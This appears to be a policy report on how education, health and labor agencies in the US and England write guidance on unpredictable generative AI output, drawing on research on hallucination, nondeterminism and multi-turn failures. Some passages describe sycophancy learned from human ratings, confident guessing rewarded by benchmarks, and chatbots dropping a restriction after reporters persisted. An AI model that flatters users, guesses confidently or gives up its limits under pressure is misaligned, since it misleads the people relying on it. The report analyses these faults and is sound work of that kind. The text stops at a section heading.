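# How education, health and labor agencies write guidance on unpredictable AI behavior

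## Sector agencies, guidance documents and unpredictable AI output

Generative AI produces new text, images or other content in response to a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known example. Teachers use it to plan lessons, doctors to write up consultations, and employers for a lot of office work. Since 2023, education, health and labor agencies have been publishing guidance on it, in official documents that give advice or state expectations, usually without the force of law. The guidance has to deal with the technology's unpredictability. Given the same request twice, the same product can produce a correct answer and then a false one that reads equally well.

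Three American and two English public bodies have written about unpredictable AI output in education, health and labor. England's Department for Education has set safety standards for AI products in schools, and the US Department of Education issued guidance between 2023 and 2025. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has published papers on devices that contain generative AI. NHS England, which leads the health service in England, has guidance on software that takes notes during consultations. The US Department of Labor published guidance in 2024 and 2026.

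### Sector agencies and technical bodies

All five are sector agencies, which are government bodies responsible for one field, such as schools, health care or employment, rather than for AI itself. Governments also run bodies whose staff study AI directly, and the strengths of those bodies are almost the opposite of the sector agencies' strengths.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the country's measurement institute. According to *U.S. Standards System*, an online guide to American standards-setting, it is a non-regulatory agency with no control over other federal agencies' standards work. Its AI center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, writes guidelines, helps industry develop voluntary standards and tests models under voluntary agreements with the companies that make them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier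 AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which let the center test their models before release.

Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute, a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It also tests leading models before their public release. The department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which uses the institute's earlier name, set out its limits at the start. The institute is "not a regulator", does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one.

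So the people who test the models cannot tell a school or a hospital what to do, and they mostly focus on other problems. NIST's center concentrates on risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The British institute's research on how reliably AI systems behave as intended is closer to everyday use, but it concerns models in general. Education departments must work out whether a particular marking tool would give the same essay the same grade twice. They have the authority and the knowledge of schools to do this, but no comparable laboratory.

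FDA is the partial exception and the most technical of the five, partly because manufacturers of many devices must show it evidence that a product is safe and effective before they sell it. FDA's staff therefore have to be able to judge technical evidence about particular software. None of the other four bodies licenses products in this way. FDA also has its own Digital Health Center of Excellence, which advises the reviewers but does not decide which products may go on sale. FDA's staff manual *Digital Health Center of Excellence* (2023) lists three divisions in the center, including one for assessing technology, and FDA's *About the Digital Health Center of Excellence* invites applications from AI engineers and security researchers.

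Even FDA relied on specialists to explain hallucination, citing NIST's work on generative AI in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its advisory committee on digital health.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in the executive branch's reports, policy documents and websites (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI and that some agencies' pages still mix the two terms. "SI" in a federal text from after that date therefore covers the same software as "AI" in an earlier one.

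### What each kind of document can require

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, depicts official authority as a pyramid, with statute at the top, regulation in the middle and guidance at the bottom. The pyramid comes from a review that covered Education, Labor and the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes FDA, so it applies to all three American agencies.

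A statute is a law passed by the legislature. It can impose duties on anyone it covers and penalties for violating them. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, for instance, defines a medical device, and that definition determines whether FDA has any power over a given AI product.

A regulation is a legally binding rule that an agency writes under powers the legislature has given it. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* describes the usual American procedure, in which the agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and takes public comments before it finishes the rule. The rule cannot go beyond what the statute allows.

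Final guidance is a recommendation that gives an agency's settled view of what the law means or how people should act. In *Guidances*, FDA tells companies that they may take another approach if it satisfies the law, and that its guidance binds them only where it cites a statute or a regulation. A binding rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) also establishes that FDA guidance is not binding. Its answer to the question "Are you or FDA required to follow a guidance document?" is "No." Lawyers agree less about interpretive rules, a type of guidance in which an agency explains how it reads a statute. The Congressional Research Service notes differing views on whether such a reading can be binding.

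FDA's *Background* describes how the agency first publishes its more important guidance as a draft for comment. Most guidance across government gets much less scrutiny. GAO found that agencies classed most of their guidance documents as "non-significant", which exempted them from the White House budget office's requirements, and that no government-wide policy covered how to produce them. This arrangement would not require an education or labor department to have an AI specialist read its guidance.

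Guidance is optional, but GAO also observed that it can change the behavior of regulated companies and the public. The size of that effect presumably depends on what else the agency controls, so the word "should" can matter much more in one document than in another of the same formal rank. A manufacturer that ignores an FDA recommendation may later have to persuade FDA's reviewers that its alternative is as good, while a school that ignores an agency's suggestion about chatbots may face no such review.

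A voluntary framework is a set of practices that organizations may choose to adopt. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is the standard American example. It requires nothing by itself, but a buyer can make it binding on a seller by writing it into a contract. A legislature or regulator can also refer to a framework in a law or rule.

In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by October 19. FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not communicate what evidence the agency will expect. The paper also leaves open whether FDA has the legal power to do what it discusses. The 2024 briefing has a similar disclaimer. FDA, the most technical of the five bodies, has therefore put some of its most detailed thinking about generative AI into documents that don't call for any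 action by manufacturers, although the law on medical devices still applies to their products.

England has the same three tiers: Acts of Parliament, statutory instruments (rules that ministers make under an Act) and departmental guidance. It also has "statutory guidance", which an Act requires certain bodies to take into account, so a school, for example, needs a good reason to depart from it.

### How a language model chooses its words

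A language model, the part of a chatbot that produces text, generates one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The model uses the conversation so far to calculate a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. Many current models write out a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, and they produce that reasoning in the same way.

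If token *i* has the score *z_i*, its probability is e^(*z_i*/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where *T* is a setting called the temperature. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the highest-scoring token.

Suppose two pupils each ask a model what year the Peace of Westphalia was signed. For simplicity, assume each answer is an independent draw from three possibilities: 1648, which is right, with probability 0.7; 1658, with probability 0.2; and 1684, with probability 0.1. The chance that both pupils get 1648 is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The chance that both get 1658 is 0.04, and the chance that both get 1684 is 0.01. The pupils therefore get the same answer 54% of the time and different answers 46% of the time, although the question and the model are the same.

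Asking twice is a useful check in this case. The two answers agree 54% of the time, and when they do, they are right 91% of the time (0.49/0.54), compared with 70% for a single answer. But if the first two probabilities were swapped, so that the model favored 1658, the answers would still agree 54% of the time, and the shared answer would be right in only about 7% of those cases (0.04/0.54). The pupil can't tell which situation applies without already knowing the date.

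Lowering the temperature has the same limitation, because it makes answers more consistent but not necessarily more correct. Halving it squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which turns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Two runs now agree 83% of the time. Pupils get the right date more often if it is the model's most probable answer, but if a wrong date is the most probable, they get that wrong date more often.

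Real answers involve hundreds of draws, and each draw changes the probabilities for later ones. If two runs that have matched so far had a 99% chance of matching at each next token, the chance of identical text after 100 tokens would be about 37% (0.99^100). Much of that variation is harmless, since "It was signed in 1648" and "The year was 1648" mean the same thing. Some of it is harmful, such as when an early draw leads to a wrong diagnosis and the text that follows supports it.

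FDA contrasted generative models with older models that outline an organ on a scan or estimate a patient's risk, which specialists generally regard as reproducible. For generative models, an agency used to testing a product once and relying on the result has to rethink what one test can establish.

### Six behaviors to look for

Regulators have often treated unpredictable AI output as only a matter of accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) found this emphasis among data protection authorities in Britain and the European Union and argued that it is too narrow, because an answer can be factually accurate and still flatter the reader or oversimplify the subject. The paper extends the term "hallucination" to these faults. A narrower meaning is more practical for comparing guidance, because different faults call for different precautions. The checklist covers six behaviors.

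- Hallucination is false or unsupported output presented as if it were correct.
- Run-to-run variation means different outputs from the same model given the same input.
- Sensitivity to wording and to long conversations is a change in the quality or substance of answers when a user rephrases a request without altering its meaning, or when an exchange grows long.
- Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.
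- Change after a model update is a shift in how a product behaves once a company has replaced or altered the model underneath it.
- Errors by agents acting in several steps are mistakes that an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of actions, often using other software, makes at one point and may carry into the actions that follow.

An agency that warns only of "inaccurate output" omits two other problems: an AI tool can give different results for the same input, and its behavior can change after an update. A teacher who looks up every date in a worksheet will catch a hallucinated one. But if the same teacher marks with an AI tool, they could read each grade carefully and never learn that a second run would have graded half the class differently. A hospital that tests a product thoroughly before buying it is not protected against an update six months later unless it tests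 again.

### Three questions for every document

The first question about any guidance document is which of the six behaviors the agency describes. A plain description counts as much as a technical term. For example, a warning that a chatbot may give two users different answers covers run-to-run variation.

An agency may also explain what causes unpredictable output, and its explanation affects what readers do about it. Readers who are told that errors come from poor training data will reasonably ask the seller for better data, and may become less careful once they have it. If they know instead that the model draws its words from a set of probabilities, they have a reason to keep checking a product that performed well last week. FDA gave this second explanation in 2024 when it described a generative model's output as reflecting "probabilistic predictions".

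The last question is who must do what about the behavior. An oversight duty is a task of checking, monitoring or correcting AI that a document assigns to a named party. One company typically builds a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which many different products are built. Another company, the supplier, adapts it and sells the product. The school, hospital or employer that uses the product is the deployer, and a teacher, nurse or clerk there reads the output. The supplier can run the same request a thousand times and count the disagreements, while a nurse sees one answer, usually in a hurry. The nurse is also subject to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when they have the means to see that it is wrong. A duty to "check the output" may therefore be easy for one party and close to impossible for another, and it is mandatory only if the document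 uses "must" rather than "should".

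## What research has found about AI unreliability

### Why models guess when they could admit ignorance

AI products often give no sign of doubt when they answer falsely, which makes the error harder for a nurse or teacher to catch. In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) used the example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to argue that hallucination is an ordinary statistical error, which the usual ways of training and scoring models encourage.

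The errors begin in pretraining, the first stage, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compared generating text with a simpler task, sorting an equal mixture of valid and false statements. Any language model can do the sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that sorts badly must then also generate badly, and they proved a lower limit on how badly:

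*err* ≥ 2 × *err_sort* − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *err* is the share of the model's output that is false, and *err_sort* is the share of statements it sorts wrongly. *V*/*E* is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones. This ratio is small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, *δ*, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, which pretraining tends to make small.

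No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so a model has to learn each one separately. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that a freshly pretrained model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors. Errors in the text increase hallucination, but an agency that attributes it only to poor data omits a cause that cleaner data would not remove.

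Relying on AI models is riskier when the facts are rare. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that don't exist, describes this as a well-established finding and a particular concern in health care and law. Both fields use many rare terms, and people often consult a model because they lack the expertise they would need to judge its answer.

Even so, hallucination is not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid it by answering only what it can with a database and a calculator, and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Companies also train their models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false answers. To explain why so many false answers remain, Kalai and colleagues looked at how the field scores its tests of models.

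Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of a benchmark's 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it guesses, it will on average get 10 of those 40 right, for a total score of 70, and make 30 false statements. If it answers "I don't know" to all 40, it will score 60 and make no false statements. Because any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score, a company that selects models by this score will end up with ones that guess.

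Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score such an answer below a fair one that contained a hallucination. They propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer and stating the confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions. A guess then raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, the formula gives a deduction of 3 points, although the paper prints 2. The guessing model in the example would now score 70 − 90 = −20, while the cautious one would still score 60.

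The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much benchmarks explain the behavior of commercial products, because companies also train on other signals. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes one such signal, human ratings. Raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training on their ratings can reward a plausible invention over an admission of ignorance. Under either explanation, a confident tone is very weak evidence that an answer is right.

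### How often the models of 2026 are wrong

Voting rules make a good test of factual reliability because officials publish the correct answers. Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, commissioned a study that put the exact wording of popular Google searches to seven chatbots and AI search products before the November 2026 midterm elections. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step. The rate varied widely by product, at one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

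McQue (2026) reported the results to a national audience in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, a story for the broadcaster NPR. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic objected that part of the test used a developer interface to Claude, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from that interface and the chatbot and found them similar. Even if the objection fails, it is relevant to schools and hospitals because their suppliers typically build products on the same kind of interface. A deployer can't assume that a product has all the safeguards of the chatbot whose model it uses.

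Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a study of four chatbots in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), by contrast, found no verifiable factual error in 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries in January and February.

Differences between the tasks explain at least some of this spread. States United asked a fixed set of common questions about three states. The Washington Post asked six chatbots for a full voter guide for an address in every American county, which is a much harder task. Its report, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), found frequent errors, including a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. An error rate describes one product on one set of questions, so agencies cannot apply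 the 13.9% figure to lesson plans or discharge letters.

Schaul and Duncan also found that many errors came from websites with incorrect information, which appeared to be partly AI-written. Kalai and colleagues' exam argument doesn't explain these errors. A product that repeats an outdated page has a source for its false answer, and a user who clicks on the link may find that the page supports it.

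Earlier tests found much higher error rates. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that in January 2024, testers judged about half of the election answers from five models to be inaccurate. One model's output included the claim that Californians could vote by text message. The questions and marking differed from those used in 2026, so the two results can't show how much accuracy improved. States United's rounds of testing allow a closer comparison. In the first, in September and October 2025, 6.9% of Google's responses and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained errors. A few months later, neither had any errors, but States United had cut the number of states from six to three, which may explain part of the fall.

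Some weaknesses have nearly disappeared. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten of Kalai and colleagues' trials, but R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, counted letters reliably. Chatbots have also become fairly good at rejecting false claims. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine. An agency that quoted a 2024 error rate today would exaggerate the problem, at least for simple factual questions.

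### One prompt, 1,000 times

The three wrong birthdays also illustrate run-to-run variation. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines showed in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the same prompt often produces different text even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token and should produce the same text every time.

The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random had less than an 8% chance of matching word for word. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

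A language model's answer to a question depends slightly on how busy the server is, because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model performs an enormous number of additions for every token, and the order of some of them depends on how many users' requests the server is processing together. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can decide which one scores higher, and all the later text builds on that choice.

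*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, found that the number and type of processors can also change a model's output. The effect was worst in models that reason at length before answering, since an early difference can change the rest of the reasoning and whether the final answer is right.

Thinking Machines also demonstrated a fix that keeps the order of additions the same at any load. With it, all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version of the fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. The company that runs a model could offer repeatable output this way, though more slowly, but a school or clinic that buys access over the internet can't install the fix itself.

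The first difference between the Feynman answers was harmless, because Queens is part of New York City. The experiment counted different texts and did not measure how many contained mistakes. For a marking tool, it would be more important to know how often a second run changes the grade.

### Rewording and conversations over several turns

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues at Microsoft and Salesforce measured differences in quality between runs in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They took 600 requests from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. One was a school arithmetic problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks when the boy will be ready for a snowball fight, then supplies the other facts over several messages. The researchers ran each request ten times on 15 models, both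 whole and in pieces, producing more than 200,000 conversations in total.

Performance fell by an average of 39% when the information arrived in pieces over several messages. Rewording explains little of this drop. When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message as a bulleted list, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, although three smaller models kept only 86% to 92%. The result is reassuring about this mild kind of rewording, but it doesn't show how well models handle requests from pupils who write poorly. Li and colleagues list worse answers to prompts with typos or bad grammar among the known faults of language models.

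To find out what had gone wrong in the longer conversations, Laban and colleagues measured a model's ability and its inconsistency separately. Ability was the 90th percentile of its scores on repeated runs of the same request, and inconsistency was the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by only 16% on average, while the gap more than doubled, to about 50 points on a 100-point scale. The same model, given the same information, could do very well in one conversation and badly in the next.

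When the whole request came in one message, setting the temperature to zero cut the gap for OpenAI's GPT-4o from 17.8 points to 2.8. When the information arrived in pieces, a gap of about 30 points remained. Laban and colleagues attributed the problem to models proposing a full answer too early, filling in missing details with assumptions, and then relying too heavily on their own earlier mistakes. The problem appeared even when the information was split across only two messages.

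On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the user gave the information in pieces, 76.6 when the user also repeated all of it at the end, and 90.9 when the user gave the same points together in a new conversation. So a teacher or clerk whose exchange has gone wrong would do better to start again with everything in one message than to keep correcting the chatbot, and an agency could explain this in one sentence.

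The study's main weakness is that another language model played the user. Real people might object to a wrong assumption, or they might leave out information that the simulated user always supplied eventually. Laban and colleagues think that the second problem matters more and that their figures are probably underestimates.

Two follow-ups from 2026 dispute the cause of the problem and report ways to reduce it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models have the necessary ability but misread what the user wants, and report that correcting this recovers much of the lost performance. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to respond to a request given in pieces as they would to the whole request, which raised their performance to 92–100% of its single-message level. This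 suggests Liu and colleagues are right that the models have the ability. But according to Chen and colleagues, even the leading models still had the problem as of May 2026.

### Sycophancy and training on human approval

After pretraining a language model, companies commonly show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict these choices and score answers, then train the language model further to produce answers that score highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues connected it to sycophancy. Li and colleagues discuss this criticism, describing assistants that constantly apologize, avoid giving offense and invent answers to spare people's feelings.

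A slight preference among raters for agreeable answers can train a model to agree with users almost every time. Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user 60% of the time. In the standard model of such choices, the odds that raters prefer one answer to another are *e* raised to the difference between the answers' scores. The agreeable answer therefore scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more than the correction. Idealized training would then multiply the odds of agreement by *e*^(0.41/*β*), where *β* is a setting that limits how far the model can move from its starting point. If *β* is 0.1, a model that began by agreeing half the time would finish by agreeing 98% of the time. Actual training is messier and includes other goals, so this figure is only an illustration.

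In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made ChatGPT too flattering. Users noticed because the change was sudden and crude. Milder sycophancy is much harder to spot because users hear what they already believe. A teacher who asks whether their lesson plan is good, for example, has no obvious reason to doubt a positive answer.

Users can also get a chatbot to drop its restrictions by persisting. Bot Mutiny describes a test NPR ran before the midterms, in which five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. The reporters then said they were in a hurry, and within two or three prompts all but Gemini gave lists to suit a liberal or a conservative voter. A deployer who tests a restriction with a single request could therefore easily conclude that it works when it doesn't. The lists are not strong evidence of sycophancy, because matching candidates to someone's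 stated views need not involve anything false, and Anthropic said that Claude's lists answered the criteria in the prompts.

### Updates and changes to the product

States United was collecting data on Google's AI answers to election questions when Google changed the product. Until the end of January 2026, the answers in a private browsing session averaged 224.5 words. From about February 2, many were just nine words and a list of links. The written summaries came back on a few days in February and then disappeared again. Before the change, 55.6% of the summaries mentioned the state's official election website, and none of the link-only responses did.

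The researchers asked Google's AI the reason for the change, and it cited accuracy, fewer hallucinations and revenue. Its answer is poor evidence of Google's motives, since a chatbot's account of its maker's decisions may be a hallucination. The study documents the change in output well, but the change concerns the product's format, and nothing in the study shows that Google replaced the underlying model. For a deployer that had tested the product in January, the effect is the same as if Google had replaced it.

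Changes can also improve chatbots' answers. On October 20, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT could now use voting information that a specialist organization compiles with state and local officials. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently revised Claude's default instructions for handling requests for voting advice, and Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, so the error rates from October may have been out of date by election day.

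A deployer can detect such changes by rerunning the same test cases, but finding rare faults takes many cases. If an update introduces a serious error into 1% of outputs, a repeat test of 100 cases has a 37% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 300 cases, and someone has to mark each one. A supplier can spread the cost of marking across many customers, but a single school would have to cover it alone.

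### Errors that agents carry forward

Mistakes accumulate when an AI agent works through a task in steps. If each step has a 95% chance of being right and errors are never corrected, the agent has a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake (0.95^20). At 99% per step, the chance rises to 82%. Small gains in reliability therefore let agents take on much longer tasks, which is one reason impressions of them go out of date so fast. The calculation underestimates the success rate of an agent that checks its own work, and overestimates it if one mistake makes the next more likely.

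One task in Laban and colleagues' study required models to turn a user's request into commands for other software. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.8 out of 100 when it received the whole request at once and 36.3 when the request came in pieces. GPT-4.1 scored 94.7 and 62.9. Those models date from early 2025, and the newest agents presumably do better. But the way they failed matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. A chatbot that makes a wrong assumption gives a wrong answer, which someone may read before acting on it, whereas an agent might already have sent the email or changed the record.

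### The "accuracy paradox"

Li and colleagues argue that data protection regulators focus too narrowly on accuracy. They also describe an "accuracy paradox," in which people trust a product more and check it less as it becomes more accurate, so a policy that pursues accuracy alone may increase the harm from the faults that remain.

Li and colleagues define "hallucination" broadly enough to include faults that a measure of factual accuracy can't detect, so part of the argument is true by definition. Under a narrower definition, the claim is that accuracy figures leave out other important faults, and there is good evidence for that. States United found no factual errors in its second round, but 88.9% of ChatGPT's answers about who was running for governor left out at least one candidate. Kalai and colleagues' exam example also supports the claim, since the model with the higher accuracy score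 is the one that makes 30 false statements.

An accuracy figure also may not show how much a tool's results vary between runs. For example, two tools might each mark 80% of essays correctly as pass or fail. The first always gets the same 80 essays in 100 right, while the second has an 80% chance of being right on each essay every time it runs. Running the first tool again changes no results, but running the second again changes the result for about 32% of the essays.

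Li and colleagues are a little too critical of the regulators. Their own paper reports that the Swedish data protection authority also recommends confidence thresholds and human review, and that a report for the European Data Protection Board distinguishes the accuracy of an agent's individual steps from the accuracy of its final result. Neither approach fully addresses sycophancy or changes after an update, but both go beyond counting false statements.

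The paradox that higher accuracy can do harm needs stronger evidence. Errors do damage when nobody catches them, so higher accuracy does harm on balance only if checking deteriorates faster than the product improves. If a product is wrong 10% of the time and its users catch 80% of the errors, 2% of its answers are uncaught errors. If the error rate fell to 5%, users would be worse off only if they caught fewer than 60% of the errors. If it fell to 2%, they would have to stop catching errors altogether to be as badly off as before. Li and colleagues make a plausible case that trust grows with accuracy, but they don't show that it grows enough to cause such a decline in checking.

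## England's safety standards for AI products in schools

England's Department for Education wrote its safety standards mainly for companies that make and sell AI products. The department's *Generative AI* (2026), last updated on January 19, 2026, lists the features a product should have in order to count as safe in schools and colleges. The department says schools may also find the list helpful when choosing products.

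The standards are guidance, not law. Most begin with "We expect", and the legal duties beside them come from other sources, such as the Online Safety Act 2023 and data protection law. In an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education*, a minister told Parliament only that the department "continues to encourage industry" to comply.

### What changed in 2026

The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, dated January 22, 2025, first set out the standards, then called "expectations", in seven sections: filtering, monitoring and reporting, security, privacy and data protection, intellectual property, design and testing, and governance. The 2026 version keeps all seven. It opens with two new sections, in which the department asks suppliers to state a product's purpose and intended uses, and adds four more on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and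 manipulation.

The section on cognitive development covers pupils who rely on the software instead of thinking for themselves. Products should give hints before answers and report to teachers when a pupil asks the system to do the work. Under emotional and social development, the department wants products to avoid phrases such as "I think" and names and avatars that suggest a person, except in short role-plays such as language practice. Products should also have time limits that pupils can't bypass. For mental health, the department asks for software that detects distress and alerts the school. Under manipulation, it rules out flattery, guilt, false confidence and designs that keep pupils online for longer. Chantler-Hicks reported in Schools Week that Bridget Phillipson, the education secretary, wanted to "get ahead of emerging harms" and spoke of a possible link between unregulated conversational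 AI and self-harm.

The department also tightened its existing section on filtering. In 2025, a supplier could meet the filtering expectation with a separate product that worked on top of the AI. Filtering now has to be part of the product, so that a school buys a complete system. *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards*, from the law firm Stone King, calls this a positive change. It does make responsibility clearer, because a supplier can no longer blame another company's add-on when a harmful answer gets through.

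In 2025, the department said it was focusing on outcomes and leaving the methods to suppliers. It has dropped that statement, which would no longer be true because the department now has a rule about method, covering which pronouns a chatbot may use.

### How the standards treat unreliable output

Four of the six behaviors on the checklist appear in the standards in some form: sensitivity to wording and long conversations (one item), change after a model update, variation between runs, and sycophancy. The department rarely describes them as reliability problems.

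Under the filtering standard, suppliers should keep filters effective "throughout the duration of a conversation". This is sensible, since NPR's reporters got four of five chatbots to drop a restriction within two or three prompts. It is also much stricter than it looks. If a filter stops a harmful answer 99% of the time and a pupil makes 50 independent attempts in one conversation, the filter has only a 61% chance of blocking all 50 (0.99^50). At 99.9% per attempt, the chance rises to 95%. The Department for Education sets no required success rate, per attempt or per conversation, and asks only that products work "effectively and reliably".

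Filters should also handle common misspellings, abbreviations and several languages, which deals with one kind of sensitivity to wording. But the filtering standards concern harmful content, so an AI tutor could explain fractions well in its first message and badly in its twentieth without breaking them.

Suppliers should "sufficiently test new versions or models of the product" before release. The department had already asked for this in 2025, and it repeats the request under both security and design. The test is for "safety compliance", so a new model that marks essays more harshly than the old one could pass. Suppliers should also review a product's stated purpose after a modification and indicate any change in its intended uses, but the department doesn't ask them to tell schools that the underlying model is different. A school that tested a marking tool in September might therefore not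 know to test it again if the model changed in January.

The standards address run-to-run variation in one line, also from 2025: "the product should consistently perform as intended". Read strictly, this would rule out a tool that passes an essay in the morning and fails it in the afternoon. But the department doesn't say how many times to repeat a test or how much variation is acceptable, so a supplier could also read the line as meaning little more than that the product should work. The department might make the standard more useful by asking suppliers to have the tool mark the same 100 essays ten times and publish how many grades changed.

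The 2026 version is most up to date on sycophancy. It bans "sycophancy and flattery", such as "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!", in products for teachers as well as pupils. A teacher who asks an AI tool whether their lesson plan is good should therefore get an honest answer. One weakness is that the department lists sycophancy under "manipulative or persuasive strategies", alongside threats and peer pressure. Training on human approval can produce sycophancy unintentionally, so a supplier that looks only for deliberate manipulation could miss it. Gushing phrases are also easier to remove than an AI tutor's tendency to calmly accept wrong answers, which does more damage.

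The same list bans "absolute, or unjustified confidence". This is a good target because models often guess in a confident tone, but a supplier can't tell whether confidence is justified without knowing how often the product is right. If a tutor answers 1,000 questions without expressing doubt and gets 50 wrong, the department gives no way to decide whether it meets the standard.

England's safety standards do not include one for AI agents. This hardly matters for a tutor that only talks, but the standards also cover administrative tools that communicate with parents. An agent's mistake there could reach a family before anyone at the school noticed.

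### Factual accuracy and the separate advice to teachers

None of the 13 sections sets a standard for factual accuracy. A tutor could offer hints first, avoid flattery, end the session on time and still give a pupil the wrong date for the Peace of Westphalia. Some sections come close, since under them products shouldn't mislead users and suppliers should have evidence that their products work as claimed. A history tutor that teaches false history arguably fails on both counts. The department may also regard accuracy as a question of quality rather than safety, but the omission is still surprising in a document detailed enough to discourage the phrase "I think".

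The Department for Education's policy paper for schools and colleges, *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education*, warns that generative AI tools "can produce unreliable information", so any content needs to be checked with professional judgment. The paper's first version, *Generative artificial intelligence in education*, gave the warning in almost the same words in March 2023. FE Week, a newspaper for colleges, reported at the time that responsibility for a finished document would stay with the person who produced it and their organization. The department has since added free training, and its *Interacting with generative AI in education* covers how and why to check output. In August 2026, it hired a consultancy to write national standards for teachers' own use of AI, according to Tes' *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks* (2026).

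This division of labor works reasonably well for a worksheet, because the teacher knows the subject and can correct the sheet before the class sees it. It doesn't work for a tutor that talks directly to pupils, because no professional sees the answer before the pupil does. Pupils can't check the answers themselves because, as the policy paper explains, people can only "sense-check the results" if they have existing knowledge to compare them with. Tutors of this kind are the products most likely to mislead a child, yet their suppliers have no explicit accuracy standard to meet.

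### Duties by party

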